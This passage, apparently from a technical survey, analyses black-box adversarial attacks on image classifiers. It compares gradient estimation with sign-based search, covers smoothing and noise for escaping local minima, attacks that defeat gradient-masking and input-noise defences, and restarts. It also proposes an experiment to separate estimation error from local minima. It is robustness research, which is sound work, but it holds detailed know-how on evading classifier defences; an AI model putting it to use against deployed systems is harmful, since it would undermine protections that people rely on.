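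Rounding has a different effect on an attack that accepts only strictly lower scores. It can hide helpful changes but can never make the attack accept a harmful one. When a system returns three decimals, an improvement of 0.0002 changes the returned score only about one time in five. SignHunter also keeps a flip when the loss appears unchanged, which lets it keep moving across a plateau, but some of those moves will be harmful. Some defences cause such errors on purpose.

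### Where gradient estimates still win

SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which is a disadvantage under an L2 limit, where the best change is largest in the pixels with the steepest slopes. If 1% of the pixels affect the loss, and those pixels affect it equally, a set of signs that are all correct has a cosine of only 0.1 with the gradient. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the bandit attack used fewer queries than SignHunter on ImageNet under an L2 limit for desired success rates above about 35%. SimBA-DCT also failed more often than the bandit attack on two of the three networks in the comparison above.

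Estimating gradients can also be the better approach for targeted attacks. Reza and colleagues' attack, which estimates gradients at the decision boundary, succeeded more than twice as often as Square Attack in their targeted tests.

Gradient estimates also have an advantage when the search must converge precisely. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used SignHunter to minimise the squared distance to a hidden point with up to 100,000 coordinates. It approached the point much faster than NES at first, but then began to oscillate around it. SignHunter always moves every coordinate by the full step, while a method that uses gradient estimates can move a coordinate less as the slope along it shrinks.

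## The view that noise and smoothing help a search escape local minima

Exact descent stops wherever the slope is zero, so many optimisation methods deliberately add random movement. An attack that estimates gradients already has random errors in its steps. Because it estimates slopes from randomly sampled nearby images, it also descends, on average, a smoothed version of the objective. If either effect can carry the search past a local minimum, that would contradict the usual claim that noisy estimates trap the search there.

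Theorists have proved that both effects can help, but the proofs cover saddle points and very shallow minima, not deep basins.

### Smoothing away a ripple

Take a bowl with a ripple on it:

$$f(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} + 0.5\cos(4x).$$

Exact descent from $x = 3$ in small steps stops at 1.99, where $f$ is 1.93. $f$ is lowest at −0.70 and 0.70, where it is −0.23. The hump that blocks the way to them from 1.99 is only 0.004 high.

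Gaussian smoothing replaces $f(x)$ with the average of $f(x + \mu u)$, where $u$ is a standard normal number. The average of $(x+\mu u)^2/2$ is $x^2/2 + \mu^2/2$, so the bowl keeps its shape. For the ripple, we can write $\cos(4x + 4\mu u)$ as $\cos 4x \cos 4\mu u - \sin 4x \sin 4\mu u$. The sine of $4\mu u$ averages zero and its cosine averages $e^{-8\mu^2}$, which gives

$$f_\mu(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{\mu^2}{2} + 0.5\,e^{-8\mu^2}\cos(4x).$$

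The curvature of $f_\mu$ is $1 - 8e^{-8\mu^2}\cos 4x$, which is positive everywhere if $\mu$ exceeds $\sqrt{\ln 8/8}$, or about 0.51, because $8e^{-8\mu^2}$ is then below 1. A function with positive curvature everywhere has at most one minimum, so the search can't get trapped in a suboptimal local minimum of $f_\mu$.

| Smoothing radius $\mu$ | Ripple left | Minima of the smoothed function | Value of $f$ there |
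|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | ±0.70 and ±1.99 | −0.23 and 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 92% | ±0.69 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 49% | ±0.61 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 14% | ±0.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 6% | 0 | 0.50 |

The false minima at ±1.99 are so shallow that they disappear once $\mu$ exceeds 0.058. With $\mu$ = 0.1, a search from $x = 3$ ends almost exactly at one of the two best points. More smoothing makes the result worse. Beyond $\mu$ = 0.51, the true minima disappear too, and the smoothed function's only minimum is at zero, where the original function has a local maximum between the two best points.

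One remedy, called Gaussian homotopy, is to start with a large radius and shrink it. In this example, a search with $\mu$ = 0.6 settles at zero. When $\mu$ falls below 0.51, that point becomes a local maximum, and the slightest push sends the search down to −0.70 or 0.70. Older versions of the method finish a search at each radius before reducing it. In *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead shrink the radius after every step, for instance by multiplying it by 0.999. They report that their method found better solutions than methods based on gradient descent in experiments that included black-box attacks.

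However, their proof guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. They mention one earlier proof that homotopy reaches the global minimum, but that proof covers only a small subset of non-convex functions, and it is hard to check whether a given function is in that subset. Work on such methods continues, for example in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025).

### A push at a saddle point

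Random movement helps most clearly at saddle points. Suppose the function falls away from the saddle as $-\gamma z^2/2$ in some direction $z$. A descent step with step size $\eta$ then multiplies $z$ by $1 + \eta\gamma$. If $\eta\gamma$ is 0.1, an offset of one millionth grows to 1 in about 145 steps, while an offset of exactly zero stays zero. The size of the random push hardly matters, since one a thousand times smaller delays the escape by only about 70 steps.

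With paired queries, the error in the gradient estimate may not provide this push. If the function is quadratic near the saddle, then $f(x+\mu u)$ and $f(x-\mu u)$ are equal at the saddle itself. The estimate is then zero in every direction the attacker tries, so there is no sampling error to move the search away.

Ren, Tang and Li (2022), in *Escaping Saddle Points in Zeroth-order Optimization*, add a small, normally distributed movement to each step and prove that two queries per step are then enough to escape saddle points. With high probability, at least half of the points the search visits have a gradient shorter than $\epsilon$ and no direction that curves downwards by more than $\sqrt{\rho\epsilon}$, where $\rho$ limits how fast the curvature can change. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes $d/\epsilon^{2.5}$ queries, or $d/\epsilon^2$ if every saddle has a direction that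 curves clearly downwards.

The estimator's noise was an obstacle in this proof. Ren and colleagues point out that uncontrolled noise can prevent escape, even though a noisier estimate might seem to make it easier. Much of their work goes into showing that estimation error doesn't overwhelm the added push. They also tested the method on the "octopus" function, a standard test with a chain of $d$ saddle points, on which exact gradient descent takes time exponential in $d$. In 10 and 30 dimensions, their method needed less than half as many queries as two methods that use $2d$ queries per gradient.

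A search can also escape saddle points when its gradient estimates are accurate. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Efficiently avoiding saddle points with zero order methods*, measured every coordinate separately and added random pushes. Their method needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient estimates, the same as with exact gradients up to constants and logarithms, provided the estimation error stays below a fixed threshold. Zhang, Xiong and Gu (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Negative Curvature Finding*, instead use function values to look for a direction in which the function curves downwards, and prove that this takes fewer queries than earlier zeroth-order methods. In all this work, the search escapes because of a deliberate push or measurement, and has to tolerate errors in the gradient.

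### How shallow a false minimum has to be

A local minimum is harder to leave than a saddle point, because every small push leads back to it. *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) studies minima created by small errors in a smooth function. The search can query only $f$, which differs from a smooth function $F$ by at most $\nu$ at every point but may be rough and have many shallow minima that $F$ doesn't have. The goal is to find a point where $F$ has almost no slope and almost no downward curvature, in the same sense as above.

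Their method estimates the gradient of a smoothed $f$ with one-sided random differences and adds a random push to each step. The smoothed function must have almost the same curvature as $F$. Jin and colleagues bound the difference by a constant times

$$\rho\,\mu\sqrt d + \frac{\nu}{\mu^2}.$$

Smoothing over a larger radius distorts $F$ more, but suppresses the error in $f$ better. To find an approximate minimum of $F$, both terms must stay near the permitted curvature $\sqrt{\rho\epsilon}$. The distortion term allows a radius of about $\sqrt{\epsilon/(\rho d)}$, and inserting this radius into the error term gives

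$$\nu \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{d}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^3}{\rho}} .$$

Within this limit, the method succeeds with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the dimension and the required accuracy. The limit is nearly the best possible. Jin and colleagues construct functions, with errors larger by at most a logarithmic factor, on which every method that uses a polynomial number of queries fails with high probability. An exponential number of queries would remove the factor $1/d$ from the limit.

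This tolerance is very small for an image. With $\epsilon$ = 0.01, $\rho$ = 1 and 268,203 coordinates, $\nu$ is about four billionths, ignoring the unknown constants. Rounding scores to three decimals can introduce errors more than 100,000 times larger. The guarantee doesn't apply to such scores, but smoothing may still work on them, because the impossibility result concerns the hardest functions.

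The result also doesn't apply to minima of $F$ itself, so the method may stop at any of them, however poor. Jin and colleagues note that avoiding all local minima of a general function is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists believe none exists.

### When noise has to climb

Random movement can also carry a search over a barrier, but the waiting time depends exponentially on the barrier's height. Suppose each step follows the exact slope with step size $\eta$ and adds a random movement with standard deviation $s$. Kramers's formula, a standard approximation from physics, puts the average number of steps before the search crosses a barrier of height $\Delta$ at roughly

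$$\frac{2\pi}{\eta\sqrt{k\,k'}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{2\eta\Delta}{s^2}\right),$$

where $k$ and $k'$ are the sizes of the curvature at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the barrier.

In the ripple example, the barrier next to the false minimum at 1.99 is 0.004 high and both curvatures are about 1.8. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the search crosses this barrier in about 260 steps when the noise is 0.02, about 100,000 steps when it is 0.01, and more than $10^{15}$ steps when it is 0.005. The hump between the two deep valleys is 0.73 high, and with noise of 0.02 the search would in practice never cross it. When the noise is too weak, the search uses queries wandering around the bottom of its valley.

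Stronger noise also gets the search over the high hump. With noise of 0.2, the crossing takes a few hundred steps, but the search leaves good valleys as readily as bad ones. An attacker who saves the best image found so far loses only queries when the search leaves a good valley, so strong noise could be worthwhile with a large query budget.

In a score-based attack with exact readings, sampling error shrinks with the gradient, so it is a poor source of noise for escaping local minima. Output noise and HopSkipJumpAttack's sampling error don't shrink near a minimum, so they could carry a search over a low barrier.

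### A preference for flat minima

Smoothing also changes which minimum a search prefers. For a small radius, we can approximate $f(x + \mu u)$ by its value, slope and curvature at $x$. The slope term averages zero, and in the curvature term only the products of a coordinate with itself survive. This leaves

$$f_\mu(x) \approx f(x) + \frac{\mu^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\nabla^2 f(x),$$

where the trace is the sum of the curvatures along all coordinates. A search that descends $f_\mu$ therefore pays a small penalty for sharp minima.

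*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from this view. (This team is different from the one that studied negative curvature.) One of the paper's examples is the function $(y\cdot z - 1)^2/2$ of two lists of numbers, $y$ and $z$. Every pair with $y\cdot z = 1$ is a minimum, and the flattest minima have $y = z$. Gradient descent in very small steps preserves the difference between $\|y\|^2$ and $\|z\|^2$, while a search with paired random queries and smoothing parameter $\mu$ shrinks the average difference at a rate of $2\mu^2$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the difference halves about every 35 units of time, where a unit is $1/\eta$ steps and $\eta$ is the step size. The effect disappears as $\mu$ approaches zero, which shows that it comes from the smoothing and not from the random directions.

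Zhang and colleagues prove that the search reaches an approximately flattest minimum in about $d^4/\epsilon^2$ steps if the function is smooth enough and convex. A convex function has no false local minima, so the theorem is about choosing among equally good solutions, not escaping a bad one. They leave the general non-convex case open. When they fine-tuned a language model, which is a non-convex problem, ordinary gradient descent also moved towards flatter solutions and in most cases reached lower curvature than the zeroth-order search.

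Flatness is also an unreliable guide to how good a minimum is. In the ripple example, the false minimum at 1.99 is flatter than the best minima, with a curvature of 1.8 compared with 8.5.

### Attacks on models with uninformative gradients

The strongest evidence from actual attacks comes from defences that left a classifier without useful gradients, which is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used steps with no derivative, some changed the image at random, and some put the image through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded.

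They list five signs of masking, which Popovic and colleagues later found to be an unreliable test:

- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- one-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger distance limit doesn't help the attack;
- even an unlimited change doesn't always succeed.

Athalye and colleagues interpret the success of one-step attacks as a sign that the longer attack got stuck in a local minimum.

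In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked two such defences with SPSA, the random-sign estimator. They used a trial step of 0.01 per coordinate, batches of 8,192 slope measurements and up to 100 steps per image, because they wanted a strong test rather than a small number of queries.

One defence compressed each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful derivative. An attack built on the undefended network reduced the defended network's accuracy on ImageNet to 15%, while SPSA reduced it to 0%. The other defence, PixelDefend, first repaired each image with a generative model, and gradients vanished when backpropagated through the long repair process. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against an attack built on the undefended network and about 10% against SPSA,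 although the SPSA test used only 100 images.

These results show that differences over a finite step can succeed where exact local gradients are useless, but they don't show an escape from a local minimum. The exact gradient was missing or close to zero, as on a plateau, and a wider step made the slope measurable again. Athalye and colleagues solved the same problem without wide random steps. They ran the real preprocessing on the image but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. This reduced accuracy to 0% on a group of image-transformation defences that included JPEG compression, and to 9% on PixelDefend.

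A model with informative gradients is a fairer test of escape. Uesato and colleagues reasoned that if such a model's loss surface were very uneven, SPSA's finite steps might find better minima than exact gradients. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent reduced its accuracy to 47% and SPSA to 51%, and SPSA succeeded where projected gradient descent failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result on another robust network, which kept 61.1% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 64.9% under SPSA.

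Smoothing and estimation noise therefore gave almost no advantage on these networks. There may have been few poor local minima to escape, since Mądry and colleagues found that restarts on adversarially trained networks ended at similar losses. The tests used a fixed distance limit, so they don't rule out a benefit for label-only attacks that shrink the distortion.

Another experiment by Uesato and colleagues helps separate noise from smoothing, because a larger batch reduces the noise but leaves the smoothing unchanged. They gave each attack on an ordinary ImageNet network the same total number of queries, split into either many noisy steps or fewer accurate ones. The noisy attacks found their first adversarial examples sooner, but the accurate attacks succeeded more reliably in the end. If noise had helped many searches escape local minima, we would expect the noisy attacks to have been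 the more reliable ones.

### Why images are hard to smooth

In an image, a Gaussian trial step has a length of about $\mu\sqrt d$ but moves only about $\mu$ along any one direction, so smoothing a single ripple takes very long steps. To remove the example's ripple with $\mu$ = 0.51, an attacker with a 299 × 299 image would have to query images about 264 units away, which is about half the distance between an all-black and an all-white image.

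Many ImageNet attacks work within an L2 limit of 5. A trial step of that length corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 0.0097, which at least halves the amplitude of ripples only if their wavelength along a given direction is 0.05 or less. Searching over 7,500 tiles instead of single coordinates would raise $\mu$ to 0.058 for the same step length and smooth ripples six times as wide, provided the ripples run along the tile patterns.

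Random pushes have the same problem. Noise of 0.02 per coordinate, which got the search out of the shallow minimum in the one-dimensional example, moves the image by about 10 units at every step. An attacker can reduce the total movement, but that also reduces the part of it towards the gap in a barrier.

Smoothing removes features much more effectively when they are narrow in every direction, and a small adversarial region may be such a feature. Suppose the loss contains a pit $-e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$, which is 1 deep and about one unit wide. Smoothing multiplies its depth at the centre by $(1+\mu^2)^{-d/2}$. For the 299 × 299 image, the pit keeps 87% of its depth at $\mu$ = 0.001, but only about a millionth at $\mu$ = 0.01. The ripple keeps 99.9% of its height at $\mu$ = 0.01, so smoothing would erase the adversarial region and leave the barrier in front of it almost unchanged.

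## Is the trap in the objective or in the estimate?

A researcher with full access to the classifier can take an attack that ended with a poor result and rerun it from the same starting image, using either exact gradients or more random directions per estimate. If a local minimum stopped the search, exact gradients should lead to the same place, and more directions should make no difference. If errors in the estimates stopped it, exact gradients should give a better result. More directions should also help, unless the error is bias, which averaging can't remove.

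| Change to the failed run | Local minimum | Random error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Same result | Better | Better |
| More directions per estimate | Same result | Better | No better |
| New random directions | Same result | Varies | Same result |

The runs must have the same number of steps rather than the same number of queries. If the number of queries is fixed, a run with more accurate estimates takes fewer steps because each estimate uses more queries.

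Both causes can also act in the same run, as on the toy function from the first section, where noise pushed the search over the hump into the shallow valley. Rerunning with exact gradients would then help from the original starting point but not from the point where the search stopped, so identifying the cause takes a rerun from each.

### When averaging helps

Suppose the true slope in some direction is 0.1, and each measurement of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, and the average has the wrong sign 16% of the time. With 100 measurements, this falls to 2.3%. But if every measurement is also 0.15 too low, the average converges to −0.05, and more measurements make the wrong sign more likely.

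| Measurements | Wrong sign, no bias | Wrong sign, bias of −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 54% |
| 25 | 16% | 69% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 400 | 0.003% | 98% |

*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) gives an example for the NES attack in which output noise of only 0.001 reverses the sign of a single measured slope almost half the time.

Averaging keeps noise from misdirecting a search, but it can't help a search that correctly descends into the wrong basin. The toy function $h$ has a slope of about 0.1 at $z = 0.994$, just to the left of its hump, so exact descent from there goes left into the shallow valley. With 25 measurements per step and steps of 0.1, 16% of searches go right instead and reach the deeper valley. With 100 measurements per step, only 2.3% do, so the more accurate estimate leaves more searches in the shallow valley.

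### Restarts with exact gradients

White-box attacks have no estimation error, so they are a natural place to look for traps in the objective. When Mądry and colleagues repeatedly restarted projected gradient descent (PGD), it reached many separate local maxima with tightly clustered losses and no outliers. This held for the five images they plotted, from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

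Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their restarts could have missed much better maxima in isolated places.

Small differences in loss can still decide whether an attack succeeds. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports tests of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Increasing the number of attack steps to 100 lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator lowered it to 52.9% by combining 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts. That test used 1,000 images, so sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points could account for some of the difference.

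This is consistent with the clustered losses. If the losses for one image cluster just short of misclassification, and one restart in 200 succeeds, the probability that at least one of 1,000 restarts will succeed is over 99%. Restarts still help on newer networks. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate on vision transformers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

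### Exact gradients can fail without a trap

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD also stops early because of its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability.

Rounding alone can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero. A classifier computes raw scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. If the correct class's logit is 200 higher than the other's in a two-class model, the other class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero. Dividing all logits by 100 reduces the gap to 2 and makes the gradient nonzero again, without changing the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence on which nearly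 every entry of the gradient was zero, and rescaling the logits was enough to make PGD effective.

Their version of PGD, called APGD, changes its step size during the search.

1. It starts with steps twice as long as the per-pixel limit, which lets it cross the whole allowed region.
2. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
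3. After halving the step, it returns to the best point so far.

Croce and Hein also designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The table shows the average accuracy of 43 defended networks under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

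| Loss | PGD with momentum, fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Scaled margin | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin improved the attack by more than 4 points, while the new step rule improved it by 1 to 2. Without this comparison, a researcher could easily have blamed local maxima for both failures. For black-box attacks, the step size is probably the more relevant problem, because many score-based attacks already use the margin and label-only attacks have no access to logits.

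Varying the step size at random also helps. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) did this without restarts and got better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no extra computation.

An exact gradient also gives only the slope at the current point, which may be a poor guide to a long step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) deals with attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Its method uses the gradient to choose candidate changes and keeps them only if the loss improves. In 17 of 18 settings, the method beat a combination of three attacks or came within one percentage point of it. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) reports that a search not based on gradient descent matched or clearly beat PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

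If exact gradients lead to the same poor result, the cause might still be the loss or the step rule, not a local minimum. To confirm a local minimum, the researcher also has to check that the gradient at the end point is zero and that the objective curves upwards in every direction.

### From a fixed distance to the smallest distortion

Most of this evidence comes from attacks with a fixed distance limit, where any misclassified image counts as success. When the goal is the smallest distortion, runs with similar losses can still end up with very different distortions. Suppose two runs end at the same distance, with margins that differ by 0.02. If the margin falls by 0.1 per additional unit of distance, the worse run needs 0.2 units more than the better one to reach the boundary. If the margin falls by only 0.01 per unit, it needs 2 units more.

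The starting points also differ. Mądry and colleagues started within a small distance of the original image, whereas a label-only attack may start from an unrelated image and then has to follow the decision boundary most of the way to the original.

The best evidence on minimum distortion comes from Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. By repeating the search at different distances, they located the smallest possible distortion to within 0.001. They compared this minimum with the distortion found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has exact gradients, on ten MNIST images with nine target classes each. They measured distortion by the largest change to any pixel.

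On an ordinary network, Reluplex finished in 38 of the 90 cases, and the true minimum distortion was on average 11.6% below the attack's result. On an adversarially trained network, it finished in 81 cases, with almost the same average gap. But in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower, so the attack's distortion was 1.4 to 1.7 times the minimum.

Carlini and colleagues then started gradient descent a small step from the original image towards the best solution, and it found that solution. Random steps helped little. The runs from the original image and from the shifted start both used exact gradients, so estimation error can't explain the difference between them. The simplest explanation is that the two starts lay in different basins.

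The failure of the random steps also affects how to interpret the restart experiments. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length towards any particular point. Random restarts can therefore miss a better solution that is only a short step away. Carlini and colleagues still take the small average gap as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks are close to the best possible.

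The networks had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, because Reluplex can't handle large ones. A larger network could have more local minima or fewer. But *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes another white-box attack that minimises distortion and also uses random restarts to improve its results. According to the paper, restarts help most attacks, especially on networks trained for robustness.

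### How sharply decision boundaries bend

If boundaries were flat, a label-only search would have only one minimum to find. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* estimates their curvature by fitting a circle to successive boundary points that an attack finds. A smaller circle means a sharper bend. The table gives typical radii, calculated from the paper's average logarithms, as multiples of the current distance from the original image.

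| Ordinary network, distance from the original | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 to 4 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, 30 to 40 | 0.04 | 2.4 |

In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the decision boundary bends within about 4% of the distance the attack still has to cover. This allows many local minima and is consistent with the finding that hard cases are a problem of targeted attacks. Robust training makes the boundary flatter. On the most robust ImageNet network in the comparison, the radius of curvature in targeted attacks at the same distance was 0.84.

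However, curvature doesn't predict how fast an attack converges. Untargeted attacks converge faster than targeted ones, and the decision boundaries they encounter are flatter. But attacks on robust networks needed more steps, even though those networks also have flatter boundaries.

Estimation error also affects the measurements, because the attack fits its circles in a plane that contains the estimated normal, and the choice of plane affects the result. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 at distances of 1 to 2, raising the initial number of directions from 10 to 40 increased the typical radius from 0.17 to 0.23. Both values are far below the 1.9 in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why. The method also assumes that the misclassified region bulges towards the original image, so it can't show where the boundary wraps around the original. In those places, a stationary point may not be a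 minimum.

Sharp bends in the decision boundary can both create local minima and bias a gradient estimated from labels, so we can't determine which effect stops an attack by measuring curvature alone.

### Why comparing attacks doesn't settle the question

Comparing a black-box attack with a white-box one doesn't isolate the effect of gradient error, because the two usually differ in other ways too. *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured how closely some black-box estimates matched the true gradient in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-34. The average cosine similarity was 0.395 for ZOO and 0.356 for the paper's own attack. Although these values are similar, the searches were very different, with ZOO using 25,344 queries and the paper's attack 3,268.

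*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) splits white-box attacks into components, including the loss, the optimiser and random restarts, and shows how many of these can vary between attacks. PGD uses random restarts but not Adam, while the Carlini-Wagner attack uses Adam but not random restarts. Xiao and colleagues' comparison of the Carlini-Wagner attack with Sign-OPT also varies several components at once.

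Recent label-only attacks improve both the estimates and the search. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* uses momentum to predict where the search is heading and estimates the gradient there, which makes the search faster and more stable. *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on escaping local optima. Both approaches can work, since the same attack may suffer from poor estimates on some images and local optima on others.

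The word "landscape" may also cause confusion. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) attributes rugged loss landscapes to the attacker seeing only labels. But the distance from the original image to the boundary is the same whether the classifier returns labels or scores. Having only labels makes that distance harder to measure but adds no local minima to it. If a search uses the labels themselves as its objective, however, the surface it searches is made of flat steps.

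Theory can mislead in a similar way. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) designs a successful white-box attack on randomised classifiers, based partly on a result that less variable gradients speed up convergence. That result assumes a convex problem, where every local minimum is a global one. It therefore supports the claim that noise slows a search, but it can't show whether noise traps the search in a local minimum.

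### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would keep the objective, starting images and step rule the same and change only the gradient. This is possible even for a label-only objective such as Sign-OPT's, as long as the researcher has the network. Let $\theta$ be a direction of length 1, $r$ the distance to the boundary along it, and $\nabla S$ the gradient of the reversed margin at the boundary point. When the direction turns slightly, the new point must also have a margin of zero, and this condition gives the exact gradient of the distance:

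$$g = -\,r\,\frac{\nabla S - (\nabla S\cdot\theta)\,\theta}{\nabla S\cdot\theta}.$$

The researcher then corrupts $g$ by a chosen amount. Write $n_t$ for the direction of the exact gradient at step $t$. The corrupted gradient is

$$\hat g_t = \|g_t\|\Big(c\,n_t + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\big(\sqrt{\beta}\,b_t + \sqrt{1-\beta}\,w_t\big)\Big),$$

where $b_t$ and $w_t$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $n_t$ and to each other. The direction $w_t$ is new at every step, while $b_t$ stays as close as possible to one fixed direction. The cosine with the true gradient is always $c$, and $\beta$ is the share of the squared error that is bias.

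Bias and variance need separate settings because they accumulate differently. Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and the search takes 1,000 steps of equal length on a linear objective. With no bias, the sideways movements mostly cancel, and the whole path has a cosine of 0.95 with the true gradient. The cosine drops to 0.69 if 1% of the squared error is bias, and stays at 0.1 if all of it is. Real bias changes from point to point, so a second version of the experiment should use the gradient of the smoothed objective instead of a fixed direction.

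The most informative images would be the hard cases that Vo and colleagues released, especially those where RamBoAttack found a closer solution. If the older attack's objective traps the search, the search will end at a large distortion even at $c = 1$. If the estimate is the cause, the distortion will fall towards that of the better solution as $c$ rises. A lower distortion at some intermediate $c$ than at $c = 1$ would mean that noise helps. Continuing every run from its end point with exact gradients would then distinguish local minima from stalls.

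The experiment needs a manageable number of queries. With 400 pairs, six values of $c$, three of $\beta$ and ten random seeds, it has 72,000 runs. At 1,000 steps per run and 15 queries per distance, that takes about 1.1 billion queries to a small network, a quarter of the maximum for one of the full CIFAR-10 tests by Vo and colleagues.

No published study appears to have run this experiment, although several have done parts of it. Ilyas and colleagues replaced most of the gradient's signs with random ones, but their attack took only one step, so it couldn't get trapped. Sahu and colleagues also compared one-step attacks, using 400 ImageNet images. The attack fooled the network on 92.7% of the images with the exact gradient, and on 87.9% with a 200-query estimate whose cosine similarity to the exact gradient was typically about 0.2. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tracked the cosine similarity, loss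 and success rate of several attacks over up to 10,000 queries, but each attack used a different search method.

Cheng and colleagues varied the number of directions in Sign-OPT, but they compared median distortions, which can hide the hard cases. HopSkipJumpAttack would be another convenient place to start, because Chen and colleagues first analysed a version that uses the true gradient and then replaced that gradient with an estimate. Running both versions from the same hard starting images would test the first prediction.

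## What happens when the attacked system adds noise or bias to its answers

When a defender alters a classifier's answers, the network and the attack stay the same and only the error in the answers changes. The defender chooses whether that error is random or systematic. This is part of the experiment that no published study has done. If random noise is what stops an attack, success should fall as the noise grows and recover when the attacker averages it away, whereas no amount of averaging should remove a bias.

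### Noise added to the image

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a system that adds fresh, normally distributed noise of size $\nu$ to every image before classifying it. An attacker who compares $x + \mu u$ with $x$ then gets the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u ,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the defender's random directions. If $f$ is linear near $x$, the measured slope is

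$$u\cdot g + \frac{\nu}{\mu}\,(v_1-v_2)\cdot g .$$

The second term averages zero and has variance $2(\nu/\mu)^2\|g\|^2$. The calculation used earlier for output noise now gives

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d+1+2d\,(\nu/\mu)^2}} .$$

When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, the attacker needs about $1+2(\nu/\mu)^2$ times as many directions to reach the same cosine. In a random search with normally distributed steps, the noise reverses the decision to keep or reject a step with probability $\arctan(\sqrt2\,\nu/\mu)/\pi$.

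| Defender's noise divided by trial step | Directions needed, compared with no noise | Wrong decisions in random search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 times | 4% |
| 1 | 3 times | 30% |
| 2 | 9 times | 39% |
| 20 | 801 times | 49% |

The attacker controls the trial step $\mu$ in this ratio. With $\nu$ and $\mu$ both at 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) had reported that small input noise neutralises most query attacks, but Qin and colleagues object that such results overestimate the defence because they ignore longer trial steps. Longer steps can also weaken the attack, however. On ImageNet, raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

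Input noise shifts the image, which hardly changes the score where the slope is gentle. To a first approximation, its effect therefore shrinks in proportion to the gradient, as sampling error does. The gradient's length then cancels out of the cosine formula, so input noise is no more misleading near a local minimum than elsewhere. This approximation fails at the minimum itself, where the slope is zero but curvature still changes the score of a shifted image.

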